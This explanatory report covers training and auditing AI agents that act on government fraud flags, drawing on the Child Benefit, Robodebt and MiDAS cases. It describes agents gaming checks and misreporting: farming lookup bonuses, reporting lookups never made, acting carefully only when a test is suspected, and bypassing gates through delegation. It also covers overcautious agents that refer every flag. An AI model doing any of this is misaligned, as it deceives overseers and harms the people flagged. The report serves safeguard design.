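T is 1 if the agent acts on a true flag, and F is 1 if it acts on a false one; each is otherwise 0. n is the number of lookups the agent makes, and w is the number of days it takes to finish. B, H and c are the benefit, harm and checking cost from the decision rule, and d is the penalty for each day of delay. Holding an innocent person's case needs a separate daily penalty, and the penalty for a referral should reflect the value of the caseworker's time. If either carried no penalty, the agent could avoid every difficult decision by holding or referring the case.

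The formula contains no reward for checking, so the agent should learn to check only when doing so improves its decisions enough to be worth the effort.

Take the numbers from the earlier worked example: B is 1,000, H is 800, and a lookup costs 20 and confirms 95% of true flags and 30% of false ones. The table shows the highest-scoring behaviour for three batches of flags, first with these values and then with one of them changed. (It ignores delay.)

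| Reward | 10% of flags right | 50% right | 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended values | Ignore | Check, and follow the answer | Act |
| Lookup costs 300 | Ignore | Act | Act |
| Harm set at 20 | Act | Act | Act |
| Harm set at 100,000 | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Bonus of 25 for a lookup | Check, then ignore the flag anyway | Check, and follow the answer | Check, then act anyway |

With these values, no lookup is worth more than about 289 points, so an agent penalized 300 points for each lookup never makes one. A delay penalty can have the same effect. At 30 points a day, a ten-day check loses the agent 320 points in total, and the agent will learn to skip it however useful it is.

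When the harm is 20, the agent acts on every flag, even the kind that is wrong nine times in ten. When the harm is 100,000, it doesn't act even on a flag that comes from the most reliable batch and has passed the check.

The bonus, which looks like the most natural way to encourage verification, teaches the agent to check just to collect it. Because the bonus exceeds the penalty for a lookup, the agent gains reward by checking every flag, whether or not it uses the answer. If the total bonus has no limit, the agent maximizes its reward by looking up the same record over and over.

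Even with the right values, individual scores are noisy. In the middle batch, an agent that acts without checking gains 1,000 points half the time, and training will then reinforce acting without checking. Checking scores 235 points more on average, but a trainer would need about 90 cases handled each way to distinguish that difference clearly from chance. If the model tries both approaches on the same cases, about 13 cases are enough. A trainer should therefore have the model attempt each case several times and compare the attempts.

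### What experiments have shown so far

This training scheme is a proposal. The calculations show which behaviour the reward favours, but a model might not learn it, or might learn it only for benefit claims. Most of the evidence that models can do something similar comes from experiments on models without special training. In Chu and Huang's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always made the best choice, which is encouraging, but the tests don't show how it acquired the skill.

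An agent's procedure can also include checking a belief against evidence before acting on it. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model audits its own reasoning. The model first writes four lines of reasoning in different styles, such as starting from assumptions or from evidence. The system selects two with different structures, and the model checks each step for faults such as missing assumptions, circular arguments and unjustified inferences. It rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit, for up to ten rounds.

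In one case, the model guessed that an arena seated 3,700 people, from a range of 3,500 to 4,000. The guess failed the audit, and the model replaced it with a figure from a source it could cite.

The researchers compared the system with other methods on six sets of questions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on questions that require facts from several sources:

| Method | Reasoning with no detected fault | Correct answers |
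|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7% | 34.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25% | 38.3% |
| Debate between several agents | 37% | 43.1% |
| Full system | 81% | 43.7% |
| Full system without the audit | 43% | 43.8% |
| Full system without the repairs | 34% | 44.0% |

The audit and repairs made the reasoning look much better but had almost no effect on the answers, which were slightly more accurate without them. The 81% is also a generous figure, because the researchers scored the reasoning with the same kind of audit that had guided the repairs.

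For government flags, this kind of audit would probably be better at finding faulty inferences than faulty records. It might reveal that Robodebt's averaging assumed a steady income. But tool outputs and retrieved documents count as evidence in the audit, so it would give no reason to question an outdated citizenship code.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated audits need extra computing and may be unnecessary for simple tasks. Their system can't yet adjust the depth of checking to a task's difficulty, let alone to the harm a mistake would do. They suggest this as future work.

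In experiments where tools returned wrong results, agents gave far fewer wrong answers when they were explicitly allowed to say that a value could not be determined. The training reward should likewise treat "not established" as an acceptable result. If holding off scored no better than acting wrongly, the agent would have nothing to lose by guessing.

### How agents can learn the wrong habit

An agent that earns points for verifying may write "confirmed against payroll" without opening the payroll system. Some of the agents in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* made up results even without that incentive. The training software should give points only for lookups recorded in the tool's own log, and deduct points if the agent reports a check that isn't in the log.

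An agent can perform a real lookup and still ignore the result. The trainer can test for this by running the same case twice with opposite lookup results. In the middle batch, that should change what the agent does. If the agent suspends the payment both times, the lookup didn't affect its decision.

The agent may also learn to choose checks that are sure to agree with the flag, and this is likely if it is rewarded for confirmed flags. The environment should include some tempting but useless checks, such as a copy of the database behind the flag that the agent can query for a small point deduction, or a second model that makes the same errors. Scoring the agent on outcomes discourages it from using them. On the middle batch, using a check that deducts 20 points and confirms 95% of true and false flags alike leaves the agent 25 points worse off per flag than acting at once.

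A training environment can accidentally teach agents a useless check. In Zhang and colleagues' workflows, the planted error disappeared when an agent repeated its query. An agent trained only on cases like these would learn to ask the same system twice, which would not have helped Maria. Some planted errors should remain when the agent repeats its query, and the separate source should sometimes be wrong instead.

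Planted errors may also follow patterns. If the software that generates them often uses round numbers or always alters the last record, the agent can learn to recognise these patterns and check only the cases that show them. It would then score very well in training but miss ordinary mistakes at work. Trainers can reduce the risk by using errors from real records and adding plenty of values that look odd but are correct. They should also test the agent on new subjects, such as voter rolls and security alerts if it trained on benefits and bank transfers. A sharp drop in its score would suggest that it had learned the patterns.

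An agent may also behave carefully only when it suspects a test. In the new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI tells its models to treat side effects as real even if a task shows signs of being a simulation. That instruction is sensible, but trainers still need to remove those signs where they can.

Finally, the agent may become too cautious. Anthropic warns that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'". In fraud work, an agent that refers all of its 1,000 flags to a caseworker, at ten minutes each, creates about 167 hours of work. OpenAI also points out that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. The training cases should therefore include many reliable flags and some emergencies, and trainers should count needless checks and missed true flags as well as wrongful actions.

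### Trained habits and built-in gates

Developers can also put the check in the software around the model. When an agent tries to suspend a payment, the software can reject the request unless it includes a logged lookup about the right person, from an approved source other than the one that produced the flag. The software enforces this rule even if the model skips the lookup or concludes that it isn't needed.

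Some products already have a kind of gate before agents act. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that run continuously and lists "a separate check before dots act" among their safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code compare every tool call with the user's authorisation, and that a human approve all payments, data exports and destructive operations.

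These protect well against an agent that exceeds its authority, but they don't test whether a flag is true. HMRC was authorised to suspend Child Benefit, and an employee approved every suspension. A gate would protect someone like Maria only if it required evidence of where she lives.

The case for gates is strongest when an agent handles many flags. Suppose a well-trained agent receives 100,000 flags, verifies 98% of them, and acts on the other 2,000 without checking. If half the flags are wrong, about 1,000 of those unchecked actions will be against people who were wrongly flagged. A gate that works properly prevents all the unchecked actions, and the needless checks it adds may lose little. In the earlier example, requiring a check loses about 40 points on a flag from the most reliable batch, while skipping one loses 235 on a flag from the middle batch.

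But a gate covers only the actions and sources its designers thought of. It can confirm that the agent consulted a location record, but it can't detect when that is the wrong check, as it would have been in Jason Vernau's case. An agent may also bypass a gate by asking another agent to act. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec tells models not to get around restrictions through delegation, but an operator would still be wise to apply the gate to every agent that can reach the payment system.

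Gates therefore suit the short list of actions that always need confirmation, while training is more useful for choosing a check and for handling everything outside the list. OpenAI's 2025 guidance proposes recording an agent's limits in a structured form, with entries for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest finishing time. An operator could add the actions that need confirmation and the sources that count as confirmation, so that the agent and the gate use the same list.

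An agent trained behind the gate may learn to request every suspension and let the gate reject the bad ones, which works only as long as the gate is there. A small penalty for each rejected request would discourage this, and trainers should also run some cases with the gate switched off. Someone may eventually remove the gate to save time, as HMRC's staff did with the payroll check, and the agent's own habits would then be the only protection left.

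## Auditing whether flags were verified

An organisation needs to audit whether its agents still verify flags before they act, because a trained habit can fade and someone can remove a gate. For each adverse action, an auditor has to establish separately whether anyone checked the flag beforehand and whether the flag was right, since an agent can be right without checking or wrong despite checking carefully.

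### A record for each action

The record should contain the original flag and its date, the upstream system's stated confidence, the sources the agent consulted and what each returned, the verification status, who or what made the decision, and the outcome.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flag | May have left the UK: departure on 3 May, no return found |
| Date and origin of flag | 12 August, travel-data match |
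| Stated confidence | None given |
| Payroll records, 13 August | No entry for this person |
| Letter to parent, 14 August | No reply by 14 September |
| Second AI model, 15 September | Agrees that the parent has left; saw only the flag and the payroll result |
| Verification status at decision | Not established |
| Decision | Suspend payments, 20 September |
| Decided by | Benefits agent, version 4.2, no human review |
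| Outcome | Parent sent a school letter on 14 October; flag wrong; payments restored 21 October |

The agent's own summary of this case might read "absence confirmed by payroll check, letter and second review". All three steps took place, but none confirmed the absence. Payroll records don't cover self-employed people, a missing reply is weak evidence, and the second model had no new information. The full record shows that the agent stopped a payment without establishing that the parent had left, and that the family went 31 days without the money.

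Software should copy each lookup into the record from the tool's log, so that an agent can't report a check it never made. It should add the outcome as a new entry without changing earlier ones. If earlier entries could be edited, an auditor could no longer tell what the agent knew when they were made.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that when a person makes the decision, an organisation chart doesn't prove that anyone oversaw it. IAPP asks for evidence such as the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention and where difficult cases go next. The record should also show what the reviewer saw, because HMRC's employees saw little more than the flag when they approved suspensions.

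Separate fields also let an auditor count cases. HMRC couldn't tell the National Audit Office how many people had received its 14-page letter because it couldn't easily extract the data, though it believed they were the majority.

### Why the status needs its own field

If each flag's verification status is recorded in a field with a fixed list of values, such as "not checked", "asked, no reply", "not established", "contradicted" and "confirmed", an auditor can query a database and find out in seconds how many of 10,000 actions relied on unverified flags. Someone would have to interpret 10,000 summaries to get the same count if the status were recorded only as a phrase in each summary.

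That interpretation can be very inaccurate. In the experiments on lost status, 60% of one model's memory notes lacked the word "unverified", but two strong AI judges agreed that only 36% had lost the meaning. The choice of judge also mattered. Hu found that GPT-4o-mini classed 75% of a set of summaries as having lost the status, while the stronger judges classed only 10–13% that way. A small Qwen model made the opposite mistake with the memory notes, classing none of them as having lost the status.

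A status field can also be lost when a language model has to copy it. Hu gave two models the same unverified claims in three formats and measured how often the status was still attached to the claim after one summary.

| Summariser | Plain sentence | Status field | Bracketed tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 10% | 23–35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20–25% | 85–88% | 35–42% |

(The ranges show where the two judges differed.)

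Neither format worked for both models, so ordinary software should pass the field between agents without going through a model. The auditor should read the same field.

### Four measures

With such records, an auditor can calculate four figures. The table applies them to the first Child Benefit rollout.

| Measure | Calculation | Child Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at the moment of action | Actions on true flags, divided by all actions | 38%, with 3% undecided |
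| High-stakes actions checked | Actions with an independent check beforehand, divided by all high-stakes actions | None had the payroll check |
| Decisions changed by a check | Planned or completed actions that a check reversed, divided by flags checked | 22%, after the suspensions |
| Time to restore a wrongful loss | Days from the first missed payment until the money arrives | Unknown |

The auditor should measure precision against the person's situation on the day the agent acted. A parent who moved abroad in 2022 and came back in 2024 is a false positive in 2025, even though the flag was once true. The auditor should also measure precision at the first step that does harm. HMRC's final decisions were presumably more accurate than its suspensions because they followed an enquiry, but families lost money when the suspensions began.

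Only a logged lookup in an independent source should count as a check. If the self-employed parent's case counted as checked, an agency could report that it had checked 100% of flags by sending letters nobody answered.

The rate at which checks change decisions is useful but ambiguous. If it is close to zero, the flags may be very accurate, the checks may repeat the flags' errors, or the agent may be ignoring the results. A manager who sets a target for this rate will encourage staff to overturn good flags.

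The average time to restore what people lost is misleading if it leaves out those still waiting. Suppose an office wrongly stops 100 payments and restores 60 of them after 20 days, but the other 40 are still stopped after 60 days. The average wait is 20 days for the restored payments but already 36 days for all 100, and it will keep rising until the rest are restored.

An agency can also raise its precision by acting only on the easiest flags, so the auditor should look at dismissed flags too and report how many were true.

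### Why appeals and complaints mislead

Agencies often judge their accuracy by complaints and appeals because they already collect these figures. HMRC pointed out to the National Audit Office that complaints about Child Benefit had not risen in autumn 2025, while it was suspending payments to thousands of eligible families. By April 2026 it had compensated 51 people, or 0.4% of those whose payments it had stopped and then restored.

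Appeals can also make a system look worse than it is. In Michigan, judges affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, but the state upheld about 30% of the unappealed findings it reviewed. Applying the appeal rate to every case would have overestimated the share of wrong findings, though a count of successful appeals alone would have missed about 44,000 reversals.

The same appeals can make an agency's error rate look too high or too low, depending on how they are counted. In an invented example, an agency takes 10,000 actions, of which 2,000 are wrong. Of the people it treated wrongly, 10% appeal, and so do 1% of the others. That makes 200 justified appeals and 80 unjustified ones. If judges decide them all correctly, 71% of appeals succeed and successful appeals amount to 2% of all actions, while the true error rate is 20%.

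The people who appeal also tend to have their documents, understand the letter and have time to argue. Errors that mainly affect people who are ill or have moved house will be rare among the appeals, however common they are among the actions taken.

Contacts from the public can still give an early warning. In the week of 11 August 2025, HMRC had only 871 open enquiries but took 85 calls about them, roughly one for every ten. It expected more calls as the scheme grew, so a short note of why each person had called would have been more informative than a rising total.

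### Investigating a random sample

To measure accuracy properly, an auditor can pick flags at random and investigate each one in full, whether or not anyone complained. The investigators should use sources beyond those the agent consulted, and they shouldn't know what the agent decided. Otherwise they may repeat its reasoning.

The number of cases an auditor needs to check depends on how rare an error the auditor wants to detect. If a share e of actions is wrong, the chance that n random cases include no wrong ones is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 5% and 59 cases, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong action.

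| Share of actions that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing three by the error rate gives a quick estimate of the sample size needed. The total number of actions hardly matters unless the sample is a large share of them, so 59 cases work about as well for a million actions as for 10,000.

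If all 59 sampled actions turn out to be right, the auditor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero. In a programme with 100,000 actions, an error rate just under 5% still means errors affecting almost 5,000 people.

Finding an error takes far fewer cases than measuring how common errors are. If three of 59 audited cases are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. To estimate a rate near 5% to within two percentage points, the auditor needs about 456 cases.

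Some cases will stay unresolved, especially when nobody can reach the person, so the auditor should report the error rate as a range. If three of the 59 flags are wrong and six are unresolved, the error rate in the sample is between 5% and 15%. HMRC treated people who didn't reply as ineligible, which counts every such case as a correct flag.

Small groups still need their own samples. Around 800 of the 23,794 people in the first Child Benefit rollout lived in Northern Ireland, so a sample of 59 would have included about two of them.

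### Inserting known false flags

Random sampling shows how often errors happen, but it takes a long time to collect many examples of a rare error. An auditor can instead insert flags known to be false and count how many the process stops. The test should be run in a copy of the system with invented people and no connection to real payments, so that a failure harms nobody.

The false flags should cover each way the match is likely to fail. For Child Benefit, the test could include a cancelled flight, a return across the Irish border and a child born after the supposed absence. For citizenship checks, it could include someone whose Social Security record predates their naturalisation. The auditor should also mix in true flags, or an agent that rejects every flag will get a perfect score.

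Results for each type of error are more useful than a total. An agent might stop 19 of 20 cancelled flights but only two of 20 border crossings, which shows that its sources can't reliably detect the second problem. The test covers only errors that somebody thought of and doesn't show how common they are, so the random sample is still necessary to find other errors and estimate how often each type occurs.

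The same method can test the auditors. If investigators recognise only 80% of the wrong actions in a set with known answers, they will measure a true 5% error rate as 4%. They then need to check 74 random cases instead of 59 to have the same chance of finding at least one wrong action.

### Rerunning the process after a change

HMRC moved its payroll check after the pilot without telling the board that had approved the scheme on the pilot's results. A sensible change-control rule is to treat test results as out of date when any part of the process changes, including the data, the order of checks, the model, its instructions and any summariser between agents.

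An organisation can keep a set of past cases with known answers, run the old and new versions of the process on them, and examine every case where they behave differently. Comparing totals isn't enough. HMRC's match rate barely changed when its search grew from one year to five, but rerunning the pilot's cases would probably have produced flags for trips too old for the original search.

The comparison has to include temporary actions as well as final decisions. For example, a rerun of the pilot with the payroll check moved to the end would have shown hundreds of extra suspensions.

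A rerun can't show how people will respond to a new letter, though. For that, the organisation needs a small live trial.

### Verifiers that see only part of the record

No auditor can read thousands of long agent logs, so organisations will use AI models to review them, often from a shortened version. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tested whether such verifiers reach the same verdicts from a shortened record as from the full one. The study used seven models as verifiers and 2,203 cases from four collections of recorded agent work. Each verifier judged the same agent behaviour with the full record and again with some steps hidden behind a marker.

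| What the verifier couldn't see | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Steps inside a composite action | 31.0% |
| Steps delegated to another agent | 30.9% |
| Earlier history | 20.3% |

When a verifier lost a correct verdict, it either gave a wrong one or gave none, and its instructions affected which. Verifiers asked only for a judgment almost always gave one. On the two collections with a clear good-or-bad answer, when steps were missing, they passed 41.3% of the bad runs they had correctly rejected from the full record. Verifiers told to decline when the evidence was insufficient passed 29.4% and declined much more often. For an audit, declining is better than giving a wrong verdict, because someone then knows to fetch the missing steps.

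Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled only 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same evidence recovered 23–33% of the lost verdicts. Restoring the names and order of the tools, but not their output, recovered 34–54%, and restoring everything recovered 74–83%. A log that records only "payroll lookup completed" is therefore a poor substitute for one that includes the result.

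Sheshanarayana and Goli replaced the hidden steps with bare markers, whereas a real summary describes them, so a good summary might preserve more verdicts and a confidently wrong one fewer. The verifiers also had trouble with full records. On one collection of safe and unsafe runs, where guessing would score 50%, most of them scored between 51% and 66%. An organisation should test an AI auditor on cases with known answers before relying on it.

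### Who finds the problem first

The earlier cases give a rough idea of how quickly different outsiders and insiders notice a problem. Times in the table are measured from the launch of MiDAS in October 2013, the expansion of Robodebt in September 2016 and the start of the Child Benefit rollout in August 2025.

| Who | Programme | Time until they identified a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists and MPs | Child Benefit | About 10 weeks |
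| Journalists | Robodebt | About 4 months |
| Internal audit | Child Benefit | About 4 months |
| Appeals tribunal | Robodebt | Under 6 months |
| Judges hearing appeals | MiDAS | About 7 months |
| Ombudsman | Robodebt | 7 months, but called the debts accurate |
| National Audit Office | Child Benefit | About 10 months |
| Federal Court | Robodebt | About 3 years |

Journalists were quickest because they needed only a few people with convincing stories. But they could publish only after people had been harmed, and a handful of cases can't show how often a system is wrong. The National Audit Office took much longer and produced the error rates, though it worked from HMRC figures that nobody had audited. The Federal Court was slowest, but the government abandoned averaging only when it faced defeat there.

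Internal reviewers often aren't the fastest to find problems, even though they have the records from the first day. HMRC commissioned its internal audit after the press coverage. Federal auditors found that the Data Integrity Boards, which oversee US matching, had not refused or cancelled a single match in their first five years. A board that meets to approve agreements won't learn what happens in individual cases unless someone investigates some of them.

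Checking a small sample could have revealed the problem sooner than anyone in the table did. HMRC opened 219 enquiries in the first week. If early cases resembled later ones, checking 20 of them against payroll records would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one person with a British job whose payments had already stopped.

### Logging and review duties in the EU and UK

The EU's AI Act will require logs, but not the record described here. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that provide these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Organisations that use the systems have the same minimum, according to the European Commission. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control,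 and other laws can set a different period.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act prescribes no log format or specific fields. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, where the German data protection site datenschutz notizen reports that logs must include the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An auditor could therefore see who approved a face match, but not necessarily whether they checked anything besides the two faces.

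| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| UK rules on wholly automated decisions | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| UK duty to handle data protection complaints | In force since 19 June 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| EU deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

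The EU dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the original ones. Other high-risk systems in use before the duties begin are covered only if their design changes significantly. A fixed rule like Robodebt's averaging may not count as AI under the Act.

Six months is also short compared with the time these problems take to surface. If HMRC had kept its logs for only six months, it could have deleted those for the August 2025 suspensions in February 2026, as the National Audit Office was starting its fieldwork. A safer minimum is the period in which the agency can still reclaim money or the person can still appeal. To limit the loss of privacy, the log can store the answer to a question, such as "employed in the UK in July: yes", instead of a whole payslip.

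*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes the UK's move from banning most wholly automated decisions with significant effects to allowing them with safeguards. The change doesn't apply to earlier decisions. People can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result, but the agency doesn't have to confirm a flag before acting on it. The rules also apply only if no person was meaningfully involved. An employee who approves a suspension after seeing only the flag would be a good test of what counts as meaningful involvement.

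Kennedys' *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* traces the complaints duty to section 103 of that Act. The duty gives people a clearer way to object to how an organisation uses their data. It may also give auditors better complaint records, though these will still leave out people who never complain.
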